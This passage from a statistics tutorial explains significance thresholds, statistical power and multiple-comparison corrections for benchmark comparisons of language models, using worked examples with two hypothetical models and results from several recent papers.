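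In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) propose dropping thresholds altogether, partly because a null hypothesis of exactly zero is usually implausible. They would treat the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it alongside earlier evidence, the plausibility of the explanation, the quality of the data, and costs and benefits. Their objection to the null hypothesis applies to many model comparisons. Two separately trained language models will hardly ever have exactly the same true accuracy on law questions, so with enough questions almost any comparison becomes significant.

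They also point out an inconsistency in using 0.005 for new findings and 0.05 for replications. Suppose one study gives p = 0.003 and another, on the same effect, gives p = 0.03. If the study with p = 0.003 was published first, the finding is significant and then replicates. If the order is reversed, the original finding isn't significant, so the second study doesn't count as a successful replication, even though the evidence is identical.

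McShane and colleagues argue that even with a threshold, journal editors would not have a fully objective standard, because the p-value depends on choices about the data and the test. The history-law gap is an example, with p = 0.029 in a z-test and p = 0.042 in Fisher's exact test. For practical decisions, McShane and colleagues prefer thresholds that reflect consequences, such as whether a firm expects to make a profit.

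In a 2016 statement, the American Statistical Association took a position on significance thresholds but did not recommend a particular one. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) introduced the statement in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, and Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles. One is that scientific conclusions and policy decisions shouldn't rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Another is the need for full reporting and transparency.

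The camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Even Benjamin and his co-authors accept that the right threshold depends on the base rate, the number of tests and how serious each kind of error would be. For a table of category scores, the most useful practice under any of these views is to report the gap, its interval and the exact p-value. A's drop from history to law would be reported as 14 points, with an interval of 2 to 26 points and a p-value of 0.029. Readers can then apply their own threshold. A p-value of 0.029 may be enough reason to write more law questions and test again, but it is weak evidence for a headline claim that A has an unexpected weakness in law.

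### Thresholds in recent papers

Researchers who depart from 0.05 don't always say why. Sutariya and Petersen give no reason for the two cut-offs in their toolbox for medical imaging models, which labels a difference "not significant" if its p-value is above 0.01 and uses a second marker for p-values of 0.001 or less.

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses a significance threshold of 0.005, saying only that the threshold is "usually" 0.01 or 0.005. The study gave four language models additions in which letter strings or words stood for the digits and symbols, and tested whether the models did worse when the words formed a meaningful sentence or question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% with random words to 82% with meaningful statements (p = 0.044), a drop that is not significant at 0.005 but would be at the conventional 0.05.

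A strict alpha also doesn't protect against a p-value that is too small. Each percentage in the study is based on 50 answers, but these came from only five additions, each asked ten times. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60% on requests for a longer text to 40% on questions with a one-word answer, with a reported p-value of 0.001. The difference is ten right answers, which could all come from a single addition. With so few independent items, how the test handles repeated answers matters more than whether alpha is 0.05 or 0.005.

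### How small a difference can a benchmark detect?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that a paired comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference to detect, and ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of a right answer. The other two terms reflect the randomness in each model's answers, divided by the number of answers per question. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on alpha and power. At an alpha of 0.05, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so z₁ is 1.96. For 80% of results to land beyond that point, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors further out, so z₂ is 0.84 and the total is 2.80 standard errors.

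In one of Miller's examples, where the answers have no randomness and ω² is 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

The formula becomes simpler when each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question. The part in brackets is then approximately d, the share of questions on which only one of the models is right. (The exact value is d − δ².) Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable difference:

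δ = 2.80 × √(d / n)

At an alpha of 0.005, the multiplier is 3.65 instead of 2.80. Models A and B disagree on 20% of the law questions. If they disagreed on 20% in every category, the invented benchmark could detect the following differences with 80% power:

| Comparison | Alpha 0.05 (points) | Alpha 0.005 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on all 600 questions | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| A and B in one category | 12.5 | 16.3 |
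| B's lead in one category and in another | 17.7 | 23.1 |
| A in two categories, accuracy about 71% | 18.0 | 23.4 |

The last row uses the unpaired standard error. A's observed drop from history to law is 14 points, less than the 18 that this comparison can reliably detect. An observed gap below 18 points can still be significant, but if the true gap were 14 points, the test would miss it about 40% of the time.

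A benchmark large enough to show which model is better overall may therefore be far too small to support claims about categories. Detecting a 5-point lead in a single category would take about 630 questions in that category, or nearly 3,800 in total if all six categories were that size. B's lead over A is 8 points larger in law than in history. Detecting a true difference of that size between the two leads would take about 490 questions in each category.

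Asking each question several times can make smaller differences detectable if the model's answers to the same question vary enough. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8.

Many published comparisons are too small to reliably detect the differences they test for. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tested methods for making AI agents more reliable on 60 tasks per benchmark. For a significant result, its exact paired test requires at least six tasks, or 10%, to change in the same direction. If a method truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none, the test would detect the improvement only 7.9% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 157 tasks.

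Anand found a similar problem in benchmarks where a language model grades the answers from 0 to 5. With the number of questions these benchmarks normally use, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points. All 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, were below that benchmark's minimum. Some of these improvements may well be real, but the benchmarks would usually fail to confirm them.

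### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

When power is low, a non-significant result provides little evidence about whether a difference exists. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos and compared how often it wrongly flagged safe clips in different languages. The classifier flagged 2 of 12 safe clips whose language their software couldn't identify (16.7%) and 4 of 46 safe English clips (8.7%). The 8-point gap had a p-value of 0.59.

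The test set contained 790 clips, but only safe clips can be wrongly flagged, so this comparison used just 58. In a simulation, the test had about 11% power to detect a gap of this size, meaning it would miss a real one about 89% of the time. If there were no gap, the test would give a non-significant result at least 95% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore almost equally likely either way and hardly helps to decide whether a gap exists. For safe clips in unidentified languages, the 95% interval for the share wrongly flagged runs from 5% to 45%.

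Power calculated from the observed gap is of limited use, because a high p-value nearly always goes with low power. It is more useful to calculate how large a gap the test could have detected. The true gap would have had to be between 36 and 41 points for the test to have 80% power, so the audit could have missed a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% more of the safe clips in one group than in the other.

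Subasi and Chudziak warn against reading the result as evidence of fairness. They did find a difference earlier in the classifier's processing, where they could use the text of all the clips. The system cuts off long text, and a typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for a typical English clip. They couldn't tell whether this led to more mistakes.

A result of "no significant difference" between two models in a category of 100 questions does not show that they are equally accurate. If the models disagree on 20% of the questions, the test would miss a true lead of 5 points about 80% of the time, so a claim of equality needs an equivalence test.

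### Why significant differences are often too large

Low power also makes significant results tend to overstate the true difference. With 100 questions and 20% disagreement, the standard error of a lead is about 4.5 points, so only an observed lead of about 9 points or more is significant at 0.05. If B's true lead is 4 points, any significant lead observed for B is at least twice the true one.

The bell curve gives the average size of the significant leads, counting those in either direction:

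| True lead of B (points) | Power | Average significant lead (points) | Significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 10.7 | 11% |
| 4 | 15% | 11.0 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 43% | 12.1 | almost none |
| 12.5 | 80% | 14.1 | almost none |

The average significant lead is between 10 and 15 points in every row, although the true lead varies from 2 points to 12.5. When power is low, the size of a significant lead depends mostly on the threshold it had to pass. At 80% power, the average significant lead overstates the true lead by only about 13%. When the true lead is 2 points, the average significant lead is more than five times the true one, and about one in nine significant results favours the wrong model.

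McShane and colleagues cite this bias as a reason not to publish only significant results. A stricter alpha makes the bias worse if the number of questions stays the same. At 0.005, a lead has to be about 12.6 points to be significant. If the true lead is 4 points, far fewer results are significant, but the average lead among them rises from 11 points to 14.

B's observed 10-point lead in law is barely above the cut-off. If a paper reports only significant leads, readers should expect the true lead to be smaller than 10 points. Reporting every category's gap and interval, whatever the p-values, avoids this filter.

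### Resolution diagnostics for leaderboards

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes that leaderboards show whether they have enough questions for the gaps they display. Let N be the number of questions in the benchmark and N* the number needed to detect a true gap as large as the observed one, with 80% power at an alpha of 0.05. The resolution ratio is

q = N / N* = z² / 7.85

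where z is the observed gap divided by its paired standard error, and 7.85 is the square of 2.80. A gap counts as resolved if q is at least 1, which means that it is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero.

For a single comparison, q contains the same information as the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. A gap of 2.80 standard errors has a p-value of 0.005, so the rule almost exactly matches the stricter threshold that Benjamin and his co-authors proposed, though the argument for it is different. q is useful because it relates the result to the size of the benchmark. B's lead in law has a q of 0.67, so a benchmark would need about 1.5 times as many law questions to reliably detect a true lead of that size. For the difference between B's leads in law and history, q is 0.25, so each category would need four times as many questions.

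The ratio also shows how fragile a result near the 0.05 threshold is. On HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 points with a p-value of 0.049, but q was only about 0.5. Even if the true gap equaled the observed one, a new set of questions of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time. An exact test on the same answers gave p = 0.054.

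Kotawala compared five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All larger gaps were resolved. To check the sample-size formula, Kotawala drew random samples of the recommended size from the real answers for three pairs of models. The test found the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

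The paper also reports that paired tests need a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than Miller's sample-size formula gives, but it wrongly describes that formula as unpaired. The comparison actually shows how many more questions a test needs when it ignores the pairing.

Among the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were unresolved, despite 12,032 questions. The number rose to six when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take 432 questions if all questions were independent, but the clustered calculation required 13,621 because the lead was concentrated in certain subjects. That calculation treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range. For a claim about only these 14 subjects, in their current proportions, the lead is well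 resolved.

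## How should many models and categories be tested at once?

B's 10-point lead over A in law has a p-value of 0.041, just below the usual threshold. But a benchmark with six categories invites six such tests, and each one brings another chance of a false rejection. If every null hypothesis is true and the m tests are independent, the probability of at least one false rejection is

1 − (1 − α)^m

At an alpha of 0.05, that is 26% for six tests and 54% for 15. (For the 15 pairs among A's own six categories, the figure was only 37%, because each category appears in five pairs, so the tests are not independent.)

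Public benchmarks can involve far more tests. MMLU has 57 subjects, so comparing 20 models with the same baseline model in every subject takes 1,140 tests. If no model truly differed from the baseline in any subject, about 57 of the tests would be significant at the 0.05 level on average, whether or not the tests are independent. Comparing every pair of the 20 models would take 10,830 tests and, if no models truly differed, give about 540 false rejections on average.

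### Two error rates

To correct for multiple comparisons, the analyst must first define a family of tests, the set over which to limit errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. Keeping it at or below 5% means that at least 95% of such families contain no false rejections.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false. If a study has R rejections and V of them are false, the rate is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the study, with the ratio counted as zero when R is zero.

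The false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate can be very different. Suppose that 140 of the 1,140 differences are real and so large that any test finds them, while the other 1,000 are zero. Testing at the 5% level without correction gives about 50 false rejections and 140 correct ones, so 26% of the rejections are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, reduces this to about 6 false rejections, or 4%. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false rejection, is still close to 100%. The Bonferroni method, which controls the family-wise error rate, lowers that chance to about 4%.

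If all the null hypotheses are true, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal. Every rejection is then false, so the proportion of rejections that are false is 1 if there are any rejections and is defined as 0 if there are none.

Controlling the family-wise error rate suits a paper whose readers will rely on individual claims, such as "B is better than A in philosophy". Controlling the false discovery rate is better for screening, where a developer wants a list of weak subjects to investigate and can accept a few wrong entries.

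### Three corrections on the same six p-values

Suppose that B scores higher than A in every category and that the six paired tests give the p-values below. Each correction method has its own thresholds for an overall alpha of 0.05.

| Category | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Biology | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
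| Physics | 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Law | 0.041 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Economics | 0.32 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| History | 0.79 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Uncorrected testing rejects four null hypotheses, from philosophy to law.

The Bonferroni method divides alpha by the number of tests, here 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and rejects the null hypothesis only for philosophy. It works under any dependence between tests, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

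Holm's method compares each p-value, from smallest to largest, with alpha divided by the number of hypotheses still left. Philosophy passes at 0.05/6. The threshold for biology is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and it passes with a p-value of 0.009. Physics fails at 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the procedure stops with two rejections, and law and the remaining categories fail automatically.

Even with its looser thresholds, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. Suppose k of the six null hypotheses are true. Before the first false rejection, the method can have rejected at most the 6 − k hypotheses that are false. At least k hypotheses therefore remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. A false rejection requires at least one of the k true hypotheses to have a p-value at or below 0.05/k, which happens at most 5% of the time. Holm's method also rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects,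 and sometimes more.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with i × α/m, starting from the largest. The p-values for history, economics and law are above their thresholds of 0.05, 0.0417 and 0.0333. The p-value for physics, 0.018, is below its threshold of 0.025, so the method rejects the null hypotheses for physics and the two categories with smaller p-values. The method can also reject a hypothesis whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the p-values for physics and law had been 0.030 and 0.033, law's would have been below its threshold of 0.0333, and the method would have rejected both hypotheses even though 0.030 is above the physics threshold of 0.025.

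This procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below alpha when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version divides alpha by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests, and keeps the same guarantee under any dependence between the tests. Here it rejects none of the six hypotheses, fewer than Bonferroni does.

Papers often report adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For law, the adjusted value is 0.25 with Bonferroni, 0.12 with Holm and 0.06 with Benjamini–Hochberg. A table needs to name the method, because readers who see only "p = 0.06" can't tell which correction was used, if any.

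Confidence intervals also need a correction if all six are to contain the true lead at once. For six independent intervals to have 95% joint coverage, each needs coverage of 0.95^(1/6), or 99.15%. This is the Šidák correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni's. With it, the interval for B's lead in law is about −1 to 21 points instead of 1 to 19.

An author can make the Benjamini–Hochberg method more lenient by adding tests with obvious results. Suppose the table also compares A with a much weaker model in all six categories, and all six new p-values are below 0.0001. The p-value for law now ranks tenth of 12, so its threshold rises to 10 × 0.05/12 = 0.0417, and B's lead in law becomes significant at 0.041 even though the law results haven't changed. The extra tests don't affect Holm's method in this way. After it rejects the six new hypotheses, the original six are left, and it rejects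 those for philosophy and biology as before.

All corrections reduce power. If two models disagree on 20% of a category's 100 questions, an uncorrected test has 80% power to detect a true lead of 12.5 points. With the Bonferroni threshold for six tests, power falls to about 57%. Restoring it to 80% requires about 54% more questions or a true lead of 15.6 points. For an average MMLU subject, which has about 246 questions, the minimum detectable difference at the same rate of disagreement rises from 8 points for a single test to 14 points for one of 1,140 tests.

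### Why comparisons between models are correlated

The six tests of B against A use different questions, so they are nearly independent. Tests of A against B, C and D on the same law questions are correlated, because if A happens to do unusually well on those questions, its leads over all three will be too large. When the models have equal amounts of independent chance variation, A's variation accounts for half of the variance of each lead, and any two of the leads have a correlation of 0.5.

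When tests are correlated, their false rejections tend to occur together. The average number of false rejections is the same as for independent tests, but the probability of at least one is lower, so Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. For all 190 pairs among 20 equally good models, Bonferroni sets the threshold at 0.00026, although about 0.0004 would keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. The gap between these thresholds is much larger if the models are near-copies of one another.

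Resampling methods use the data to account for correlation between the tests. In the Westfall–Young method, from 1993, the analyst randomly shuffles the models' results within each question, recalculates the p-values for all pairs of models and records the smallest. After thousands of shuffles, a pair's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below that pair's original p-value. Each shuffle affects all the comparisons at once, so the smallest p-values reflect how strongly the tests are correlated.

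The Romano–Wolf method, from 2005, can use the bootstrap instead:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement, keeping all the models' answers to a question together.
2. For every pair of models, subtract the observed gap from the resampled gap and divide by the standard error.
3. Record the largest absolute value over all pairs.
4. After many repetitions, take the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed as the threshold.
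5. Reject the null hypothesis for each pair whose observed gap, in standard errors, exceeds the threshold.
6. Repeat with only the remaining pairs until there are no new rejections.

In the example with 20 models, the first threshold would be about 3.54 standard errors, compared with 3.65 for Bonferroni. If the questions form clusters, the analyst should draw whole clusters.

Shaffer's procedure uses the logical relations between hypotheses instead of resampling. With three models, Holm's method divides alpha by 3, then 2, then 1. But if A and B truly differ, C can equal at most one of them, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. After the first rejection, both remaining p-values can be compared with the full 0.05. This doesn't help with the six tests of B against A, because a lead in physics doesn't logically imply anything about law.

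### How the methods compare in simulations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduced evalstats, a software package that chooses tests and corrections automatically, and used simulations to set its defaults. The simulations compared 3, 5, 10 or 20 systems, such as models or prompts, on 15 to 1,000 shared questions, with 500 repetitions per setting. Scores were right-or-wrong, continuous from 0 to 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. Most corrections adjusted McNemar's mid-p-values for right-or-wrong scores and p-values from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the others. The resampling methods calculated their own p-values.

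The table shows the averages for right-or-wrong and continuous scores. Power here is the probability of finding that the best system differs significantly from every other system. This standard is demanding because, with 20 systems, it requires rejecting 19 null hypotheses.

| Method | Family-wise error, right-or-wrong | Power, right-or-wrong | Family-wise error, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
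| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 36.4% |
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

The Friedman–Nemenyi procedure, an older standard in machine learning, compares systems by their average ranks. The clearest result is that it had about a third of the power of the other methods on right-or-wrong scores, which produce many ties.

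The reassuring error rates for Benjamini–Hochberg come from simulations in which all the systems were equally good. In that case the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate, so the method controls both. When some differences are real and others are zero, as in most leaderboards, it can make a false rejection in many more families. Arawjo included the method only for reference.

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 questions or more, and Shaffer's procedure for smaller samples or when a paper has to report the pairwise tests' own p-values. Shaffer's procedure is also safer if any system has fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers. On samples of real benchmark answers, Romano–Wolf's family-wise error rate was 7.8% with 10 questions and 2.5% with 30. Westfall–Young's error rate reached 6.9% at one sample size in the simulations, and it took about 35 times as long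 to run as Romano–Wolf.

In the simulations, though, Romano–Wolf and Shaffer have almost identical power, as the table shows, and on real benchmark data Shaffer was slightly ahead, with 15.1% against 14.3%. For right-or-wrong answers, Shaffer's procedure, or Holm's where Shaffer's doesn't apply, is easier to explain and loses little or no power.

### One claim, one table or one paper?

A correction is easy to compute once the family of tests is chosen, but statistical theory doesn't dictate that choice. Suppose that B's developer trained it on legal texts and announced a single test, on law. The family then has one test, and the lead in law is significant, with p = 0.041. If the family is a table of six categories, the same lead isn't significant under Holm's method. If the paper compares four models, it has six pairs of models in each of six categories, or 36 tests. The first threshold then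 drops to 0.0014, and even the lead in philosophy, with p = 0.004, isn't significant.

To decide which tests belong in the family, it helps to ask which combinations of results would lead the author to make the claim. A rejection in any of the six categories would support "B beats A in at least one subject", so all six tests belong in the family. "B beats A in every subject" requires six rejections and needs no correction. If that claim is false, at least one null hypothesis is true, and the author can make the claim only by falsely rejecting it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The claim about law alone needs no correction for the other categories if the author chose law in advance. If the author picked law because it stood out in the scores, the other five tests also belong in the family, since any of those categories could have been picked the same way.

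Recent papers differ on which tests to correct together. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that corrects across all pairwise comparisons of systems on one dataset and one metric. Users can reduce the number of tests by choosing in advance to compare one system with the rest, or to compare only neighbours in an expected ranking. For 20 systems, either choice cuts the number from 190 to 19. The ranking must be based on something other than the scores, such as the number of parameters.

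The software uses Holm–Šidák thresholds, which replace 0.05/m with the slightly larger 1 − 0.95^(1/m). Holm's original method controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence. Ackerman and colleagues say the same of this variant, but that isn't strictly true. If two p-values are never small at the same time, the error rate with two tests is 2 × 0.0253, or 5.06%. The excess is harmless because the rate can't exceed about 5.13%, however many tests there are.

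*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) tested whether different ways of asking multiple-choice questions change accuracy. It used McNemar's test with Holm's correction to compare nine alternatives with direct prompting on four models, making 36 comparisons on each of two benchmarks. Holm's threshold for the smallest p-value would be 0.0056 if each model's nine comparisons on a benchmark were corrected separately, 0.0014 if all 36 on a benchmark were corrected together, and 0.0007 if all 72 were.

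Instructing Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering raised its accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions from 84.5% to 86.8%. If exactly one of the two prompts produced a correct answer on 10% of the questions, the p-value would be about 0.015. That would be significant for a single planned comparison, but it could easily not be significant in a family of nine or 36 comparisons, depending on how many smaller p-values the family contains.

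Another option is to apply Benjamini–Hochberg across categories for each pair of models separately, with no correction across pairs. This controls the false discovery rate for a reader interested in only one pair, but not for the paper as a whole. If 20 pairs are tested this way at the 5% level, and the pairs are independent and have no real differences, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64%. An author who then writes about the one pair with a significant category is reporting a result that hasn't been corrected for the number of pairs tested.

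The author should choose both the family of tests and the metrics before seeing the scores. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for studying how language models treat different users, recommends choosing metrics in advance because reporting only those with significant differences leads to false positives. If a paper lists every test with its unadjusted p-value, readers can also correct for the family that matters to them.

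### Testing in levels

Hierarchical testing avoids the choice between one large family of tests and many small ones. The analyst first tests whether a model differs from the baseline in any category, and tests individual categories only if that first result is significant.

For B and A, the first step could use Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values into one statistic:

χ² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

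If all T null hypotheses are true, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. The six p-values give 37.6 with 12 degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.0002. This is strong evidence that the models differ in at least one category, even though the Bonferroni correction rejects the null hypothesis for only one.

If this first test shows that the models differ somewhere, at most five of the six null hypotheses can be true, so Holm's method can start with 0.05/5 instead of 0.05/6. The family-wise error rate stays at 5% or below because the analyst reaches the second step only 5% of the time if all six null hypotheses are true, and the relaxed thresholds are strict enough if at least one is false. Here the second step still rejects the null hypothesis only for philosophy and biology.

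A test of overall accuracy is a poor first step. If model B is 10 points better than model A in three of six equally sized categories and 10 points worse in the other three, their overall accuracies are equal, and the analyst would probably never test the categories separately.

With 20 models and 57 subjects, the first level has 20 tests, each comparing one model with the baseline. To control false discoveries, the analyst can run Benjamini–Hochberg on these 20 tests, then on the subject tests for each model that passes, with a stricter alpha to allow for the selection. If 4 of the 20 models pass, the alpha for their subjects is 0.05 × 4/20 = 0.01. This procedure limits the average false discovery rate over the selected models and reduces the number of subject tests from 1,140 to 228.

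### The case against correction

In *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that researchers shouldn't routinely correct for multiple comparisons. Correction reduces false positives but causes researchers to miss more real effects, as the drop in power from 80% to 57% illustrates. Rothman also objected to the assumption behind routine correction that chance is the first explanation for everything researchers observe, which he called the "universal null hypothesis", because empirical science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings.

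One reply is that Holm's guarantee holds for any mixture of true and false null hypotheses, so the corrections don't assume that chance explains everything. Benchmarks also sometimes produce cases where every null hypothesis is true. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same settings on 25,282 questions, and the score changed on 331 of them, 163 from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. An engineer who checks every software update on dozens of categories will face this situation constantly, and uncorrected tests would raise a false alarm most weeks.

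Rothman's objection is stronger for two separately trained models, because their true accuracies almost always differ at least slightly, so rejecting the hypothesis that they are equal is seldom strictly wrong. The greater risks are getting the direction of the difference wrong or overstating its size, and a stricter threshold helps only with the direction. Partial pooling addresses overstatement more directly because it adjusts the estimates themselves.

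The consequences of each kind of error also matter. A developer who can write 200 new philosophy questions in a week loses little by following a false lead, so Rothman's advice suits that situation well. But a published claim that a model is unreliable in law may influence purchases for years without anyone testing it again. In either case, leaving results uncorrected is defensible only if the paper reports all the tests. If four of six results are significant, for example, readers need to know about all six to judge the four properly.

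### One decision from several benchmarks

An engineer who wants to deploy a compressed model may need only a single verdict across all categories on whether the model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues test the null hypothesis that accuracy is unchanged on every benchmark against the alternative that it has dropped on at least one. They propose three ways to test this, all based on a one-sided version of McNemar's exact test.

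The pooled test treats the benchmarks as one large dataset and adds up the changed answers across them. It has the most power when compression does a little damage everywhere. Unlike the other two tests, it gives the same result however the questions are divided into categories.

The max-drop test looks for damage concentrated in one place. If a benchmark has b answers that went from right to wrong and c that went from wrong to right, its statistic is

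z = (b/(b + c) − 0.5) / √(0.25/(b + c))

The test uses the largest z across all benchmarks. To find its p-value, the analyst simulates what the largest z would be if each changed answer were equally likely to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The Westfall–Young method uses the same idea, but this test is simpler because the benchmarks have separate questions and their results are independent.

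The third option is Fisher's method, which combines the one-sided p-values of the individual benchmarks. In simulations with 1 to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was best when accuracy fell slightly on every benchmark, the max-drop test was best when it fell on only one, and Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

Kübler and colleagues applied all three to variants of several models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving out one for the 70B model:

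| Variant | Change in accuracy (points) | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, run again | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.61 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

A test that pools all questions can miss a drop in accuracy in one category. The 8B model with 8-bit weights has a negligible overall drop, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The pooled test did not detect this drop because GPQA has just 1,192 of the 25,282 questions.

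Kübler and colleagues combine the three p-values by flagging a model if any of them is below alpha. This keeps the false positive rate to at most 3α, or 15% at an alpha of 0.05, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, an engineer has to compare each p-value with 0.0167. At that threshold, the 8B model with 8-bit weights would still fail the check, but the last model in the table would pass.

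That last model is the main evidence for the paper's claim that the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points. The smallest p-value from its three tests is 0.025, which is modest support, and the study examined 17 variants without correcting across them. An engineer who only wants to use one variant doesn't need that correction, but the other 16 are relevant to a general claim about which drops the method can detect.

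### Screening 128 models for language effects

With more than a hundred models, researchers can use the results themselves to help design a more powerful test. *BONuS* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for this. The current version of the paper applies it to about 1.67 million votes on 128 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

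They wanted to know which models are unusually strong or weak in German, French, Spanish, Portuguese or Italian. The analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into strengths. Leaving out 13 other features of the prompts, the formula is

log-odds(a beats b) = strength of a − strength of b + language effect of a − language effect of b

Each model has five language effects, and testing the single null hypothesis that all five are zero reduces the number of tests from 640 to 128. The conventional approach scales the five effects by their uncertainty, adds up their squares and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the 128 resulting p-values. With a false discovery rate of 10%, this approach detected language effects in 34 models.

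The sum of squares gives equal weight to all patterns of effects. If models that are strong in Spanish are usually strong in Portuguese and Italian too, a test weighted towards this pattern would have more power. But learning the pattern from the same data used for the test would normally produce too many false positives.

BONuS prevents this by mixing in synthetic results. The analyst generates artificial sets of five effects that contain only noise, hides them among the real ones and fits a scoring rule without knowing which are which. The method then removes the lowest-scoring results in stages, reveals whether each was real or synthetic, and refits the rule. If there are m real and s synthetic results at the start, the estimated share of false discoveries among those still left is

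(m / (s + 1)) × (synthetic results left + 1) / (real results left)

The procedure stops when this falls to 10% or below. For example, if it started with 128 real and 128 synthetic results, it would stop with 40 real and 3 synthetic results left, because (128/129) × 4/40 is 0.099. It would then reject the null hypothesis for those 40 models.

BONuS found 40 to 47 models with language effects when there were at least as many synthetic results as real ones. With half as many synthetic results as real ones, it found only 28, fewer than the conventional method. Each synthetic result then counts about twice as much, which makes the estimate coarse. Li and colleagues generally recommend 0.5 to 3 synthetic results per real one, a range that includes the setting that gave 28. An analyst should therefore choose the number in advance; otherwise, part of the gain over the conventional method could come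 from trying several settings.

The proof that BONuS controls the false discovery rate also assumes that the results for different models are independent. In Chatbot Arena, every vote for one model is a vote against another, so the results are only approximately independent. A rejection also doesn't show which language is responsible. To claim that a model is weak in German, the analyst would need a further test within that model, corrected for the five languages and for the selection of the model.

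## What changes when a comparison is chosen after the scores are seen?

Model A scores highest in history, at 78%, and lowest in philosophy, at 61%. A two-proportion z-test of the 17-point gap gives p = 0.009. That would be strong evidence if the analyst had chosen these two categories before running the benchmark. But if the analyst chose them because they had the highest and lowest scores, the p-value is too small. Some category always scores highest and another lowest, so a valid test compares the 17-point gap with the gap between highest and lowest that chance alone tends to produce.

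If A's true accuracy is 70% in all six categories, each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. By chance alone, the highest and lowest of six such scores differ by 2.53 standard errors on average, or about 12 points.

### The largest of 15 gaps

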